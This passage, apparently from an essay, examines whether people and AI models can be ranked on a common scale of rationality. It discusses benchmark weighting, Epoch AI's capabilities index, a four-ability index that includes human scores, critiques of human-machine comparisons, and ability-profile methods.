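|---|---|---|
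| One half | 0.675 | **0.800** |
| Two thirds | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Four fifths | **0.840** | 0.740 |

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how the tests are divided. If a researcher splits the deduction problems into two tests and gives those and the puzzle test equal weight, deduction counts twice as much as puzzles.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a high score offset a low one, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, penalises a low score more heavily. With a weight of 0.7 on puzzles, the person leads by 0.785 to 0.760 on the ordinary average, but the system leads by 0.755 to 0.733 on the geometric mean.

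The same effect appears in real data from the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, where models did better on genuine riddles and people did better on riddles without a trick. Given the average scores, people would beat the models on any test in which fewer than about 46% of the riddles were genuine.

In these examples the norm is correctness. A scale of rationality could instead compare each agent with the best its own limits allow, as bounded optimality does. A pocket calculator running the best possible program for its chip would then get a perfect score and outrank a far more capable language model that fell short of its own potential. Nobody knows the best program for a brain or a large network, so researchers can't calculate this score for either, and the indices they do calculate measure capability.

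### Norms that apply to any agent

The case for a common scale starts from norms that don't depend on what an agent is made of. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can sell it one swap after another until it has its original drink back and less money. This is bad for both a person and a shopping program. Expected-utility theory rules out such circular preferences and also requires consistent choices between gambles.

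*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites four axioms for a rational agent. Its beliefs should rest on real information, its reasoning should be logically consistent, irrelevant context should not change its choices, and it should be able to rank its options. A model that gets a sum wrong after a remark about cats violates the axiom about irrelevant context, as does a voter whose opinion depends on the wording of a poll.

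Judging people and AI systems by the same norms doesn't guarantee a single ranking, because one can do better by some norms and worse by others. In the studies that Reusens and colleagues review, language models discounted future rewards more steeply than people did and were easier to influence with nudges, but their choices between gambles were more consistent. A program can also easily be consistent without being useful, for example by always picking the first option in alphabetical order.

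The other argument for a single scale is that the choice of weights matters less if models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between different kinds of test, such as mathematics and coding, as within one kind.

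Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Agreement may be lower among benchmarks that cover only recent models.

### How a capability index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these correlations in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model *m* has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

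$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty.

WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is the reference point, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. The researchers estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. For a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%.

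Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but the overlaps allow the method to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

The published index uses arbitrary units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point improvement should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130.

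Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Their formula leaves out speed and price, and their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Highly specialised models can score low despite excelling in their own field, so Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

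Some models also depart from the formula in a consistent way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmarks that best account for differences between models. The first combination, in which every benchmark counts positively, accounts for about half the variation. The second accounts for much less and may partly be noise. The models at one end of it, all versions of Claude, are good at long practical tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. Models at the other end show the opposite pattern.

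Benchmark scores could rise together because models have one underlying ability (which Epoch AI calls the "deep" possibility) or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at once (the "contingent" one). Epoch AI notes that the scores would look much the same in both cases. If the correlations come from what developers choose to work on, there is no reason to expect the same abilities to go together in people.

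The number of factors also depends on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that analyses of language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models researchers include and to the limited range of the benchmarks.

### Adding people to the index

A one-number index cannot represent two solvers with opposite strengths. Its S-shaped curve always rises with capability, so the formula predicts that a person with a higher capability than a model will do better on every benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes the results of adding human scores. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

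To fit everyone on one scale, the researchers first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This removed much of the evidence against a single scale. They then put those benchmarks back and gave each solver four abilities instead of one. The new version predicted scores that it had not seen much better than the single index did. They compared models with nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts:

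| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the leading models |

These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available. The researchers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The calculation also gave two different answers across ten runs, and in four of them the best models were still below average adults on abstract puzzles. The analysis predates GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Better models could eventually lead on all four abilities, and the ranking on those abilities would then no longer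 depend on how they are weighted.

Even a total score on one type of task can hide differences, such as the weak correlation between which grid puzzles people and models find hard. The choice of tests also affects the ranking. Psychologists designed many classic reasoning problems to expose human shortcuts, so a solver with different weaknesses can do well on them without being more rational in general. ARC-AGI-3 is slanted toward people, since it was meant to be easy for them and hard for AI. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the assumption that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks originally meant for people.

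### Do human and machine judgement differ at every stage?

A more radical objection is that people and models don't make judgements in the same sense at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide judgement into seven stages and claim that people and language models differ at each one. Their article offers no new experiments, but other evidence bears on most of the stages:

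| Stage | Claimed difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | People perceive a scene, while models receive text | Many models now accept images and sound, but they don't explore their surroundings with a body |
| Parsing it | People identify objects and intentions, while models cut text into tokens | Regrouping digits changes accuracy, so tokens do cause some errors |
| Using experience | People remember events and have concepts, while models have only associations | The reversal curse supports a difference in how models store facts |
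| Motivation | People have goals and emotions, while models have no preferences | Newer models make fairly stable choices, which doesn't show that they care about the outcome |
| Reasoning | People use causal models, while models rely on correlations | People and models made similar mistakes when a changed word altered cause and effect |
| Monitoring errors | People can notice that they are unsure, while models cannot | A model's internal activity can predict its failure before it answers |
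| Final judgement | People have values and something at stake, while models predict text | Models don't suffer from their mistakes, but this need not make an answer worse |

The claim is strongest for the early stages, where the inputs clearly differ. But an unusual input doesn't show that later stages are missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's trouble with the letters in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, which reveals little about how well the model reasons.

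The claim is weakest for error monitoring. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they have no awareness of their own uncertainty, and that phrases such as "I'm not sure" are only words. The classifier in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* contradicts the claim that models have no internal warnings of failure, though it doesn't prove that they use them.

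People can also be confidently wrong. In a well-known memory experiment that Grzankowski and colleagues describe, participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later report with confidence that they also saw "sleep", which was not on the list. Some of language models' false statements may have a similar cause, since they too consist of plausible associations.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe people and models at different levels. At the fourth stage, they contrast human emotions and goals with a model's "statistical inference via neural layers". An account of people in terms of neurons and chemical signals would sound just as mechanical. To show that a model lacks goals, they would need to compare people and models at the same level of description.

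Whether the seven differences matter for a common scale depends on what the scale measures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models can give accurate answers, but are concerned that models don't evaluate evidence to reach them. If a scale measures the quality of decisions, a difference in process matters only when it changes a decision. If rationality requires beliefs that the agent has tested against evidence, and models have no beliefs, then models don't belong on the scale, even at the bottom.

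### Unfair comparisons

A scale can also misplace machines because researchers misunderstand people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), Buckner examined four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, break down easily, are impossible to interpret, and exploit loopholes instead of solving the problem. He argued that such criticisms often compare the networks with an idealised human. For example, critics count every training image a network receives, but a child playing with one toy also receives a new piece of data each time she sees it from a different angle.

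Millière and Rathkopf warn against overlooking abilities that take an unfamiliar form. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for treating every failure as a sign that an ability is missing, even when something else about the test caused it. For example, Hu and Frank tested models' grammar both by asking which of two sentences was better and by measuring which one the models assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results because it did not require the models to answer a question about grammar.

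Test scores can also understate what a network has learned. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to interfere with its performance on test problems until further training removed them.

The opposite mistake is anthropomorphism, crediting a machine with human qualities without good evidence. Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people work. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do other things that the exam doesn't test, but a model with the same score may not. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should not correct this mistake by adopting the opposite bias. They accept human abilities as a starting point for investigating models, but not as the definition of what counts as an ability.

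### Ability profiles

Researchers can report a profile of separate abilities instead of a total, and compare it with what each question demands. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, who has long argued for evaluating natural and artificial intelligence within one framework, helped develop such a method, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It rates questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

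In a simplified example with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2. Someone comparing only the averages would wrongly expect success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 models on them. They define an ability as the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. This measure depends less on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of one group of science questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would lower that figure below 40%, but the model's estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

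Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often the classifier gave a question that the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. The classifiers scored 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

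Profiles can also explain why studies reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, which describes research published in *Nature* in April 2026, attributes the contradiction to tests that demand very different levels of reasoning.

However, the method requires every question to be rated, and the ratings depend on a language model, GPT-4o, although its ratings mostly agreed with those of five people. The study covered models up to OpenAI's o1 and did not measure profiles for people. The scales also come largely from human psychology. None of them accounts for how a tokenizer splits a word or the order in which a model learned a fact, so a question rated easy on every scale could still trigger a non-human error.

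### Partial orderings and separate scores

Another option is to rank two solvers only when one is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something. In the invented example, an older system that scored 0.60 on puzzles and 0.35 on deductions would rank below both the person and the newer system, whatever the weights. The person and the newer system would remain unranked relative to each other. Similarly, in the four-ability index, experts rank at or above generalists, but no order is assumed between a top performer and a committee of experts.

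Such a ranking avoids arbitrary weights but often gives no answer. If two solvers have *k* unrelated abilities and each is equally likely to be better at any one of them, the chance that one is better at all of them is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

Suppose two agents are equally likely to be better at each ability, and the abilities are independent. The chance that one agent is better at all of them is one in two for two abilities, one in eight for four, and about one in 131,000 for 18. Real abilities are correlated, so researchers could rank more pairs than these figures suggest, but adding abilities still makes it less likely that one agent is better at all of them.

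Researchers can also score correctness and human-likeness separately, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did when they distinguished models' human-like mistakes from other mistakes. Human-like errors are useful in a model that predicts how customers will misread a form, but harmful in one that checks an accountant's work, where the model's errors should differ from the accountant's. Scoring human-likeness requires human answers to the same questions.

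### When one number is enough

A single score works well when the decision determines how much each task counts. An office that needs help with one puzzle for every four deductions can give puzzles a weight of 0.2. The system then scores 0.86 and the person 0.51, so the system should do the work if the two cost the same and their mistakes do equal harm. If the costs differ, the office can subtract them from the scores, as resource-rational analysis does, but either way the ranking applies only to that office.

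An index is also adequate for tracking progress across many AI models or making a shortlist. Ho and colleagues designed theirs partly to measure trends, and Zhou and colleagues agree that average accuracy can help people choose between systems. Shortlisted models still need to be tested on the intended task.

A single score is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a particular answer or how closely to supervise a system. Two systems that each prepare 98% of a clinic's letters correctly get the same score, even if one system's mistakes are misspelled street names and the other's are wrong doses.
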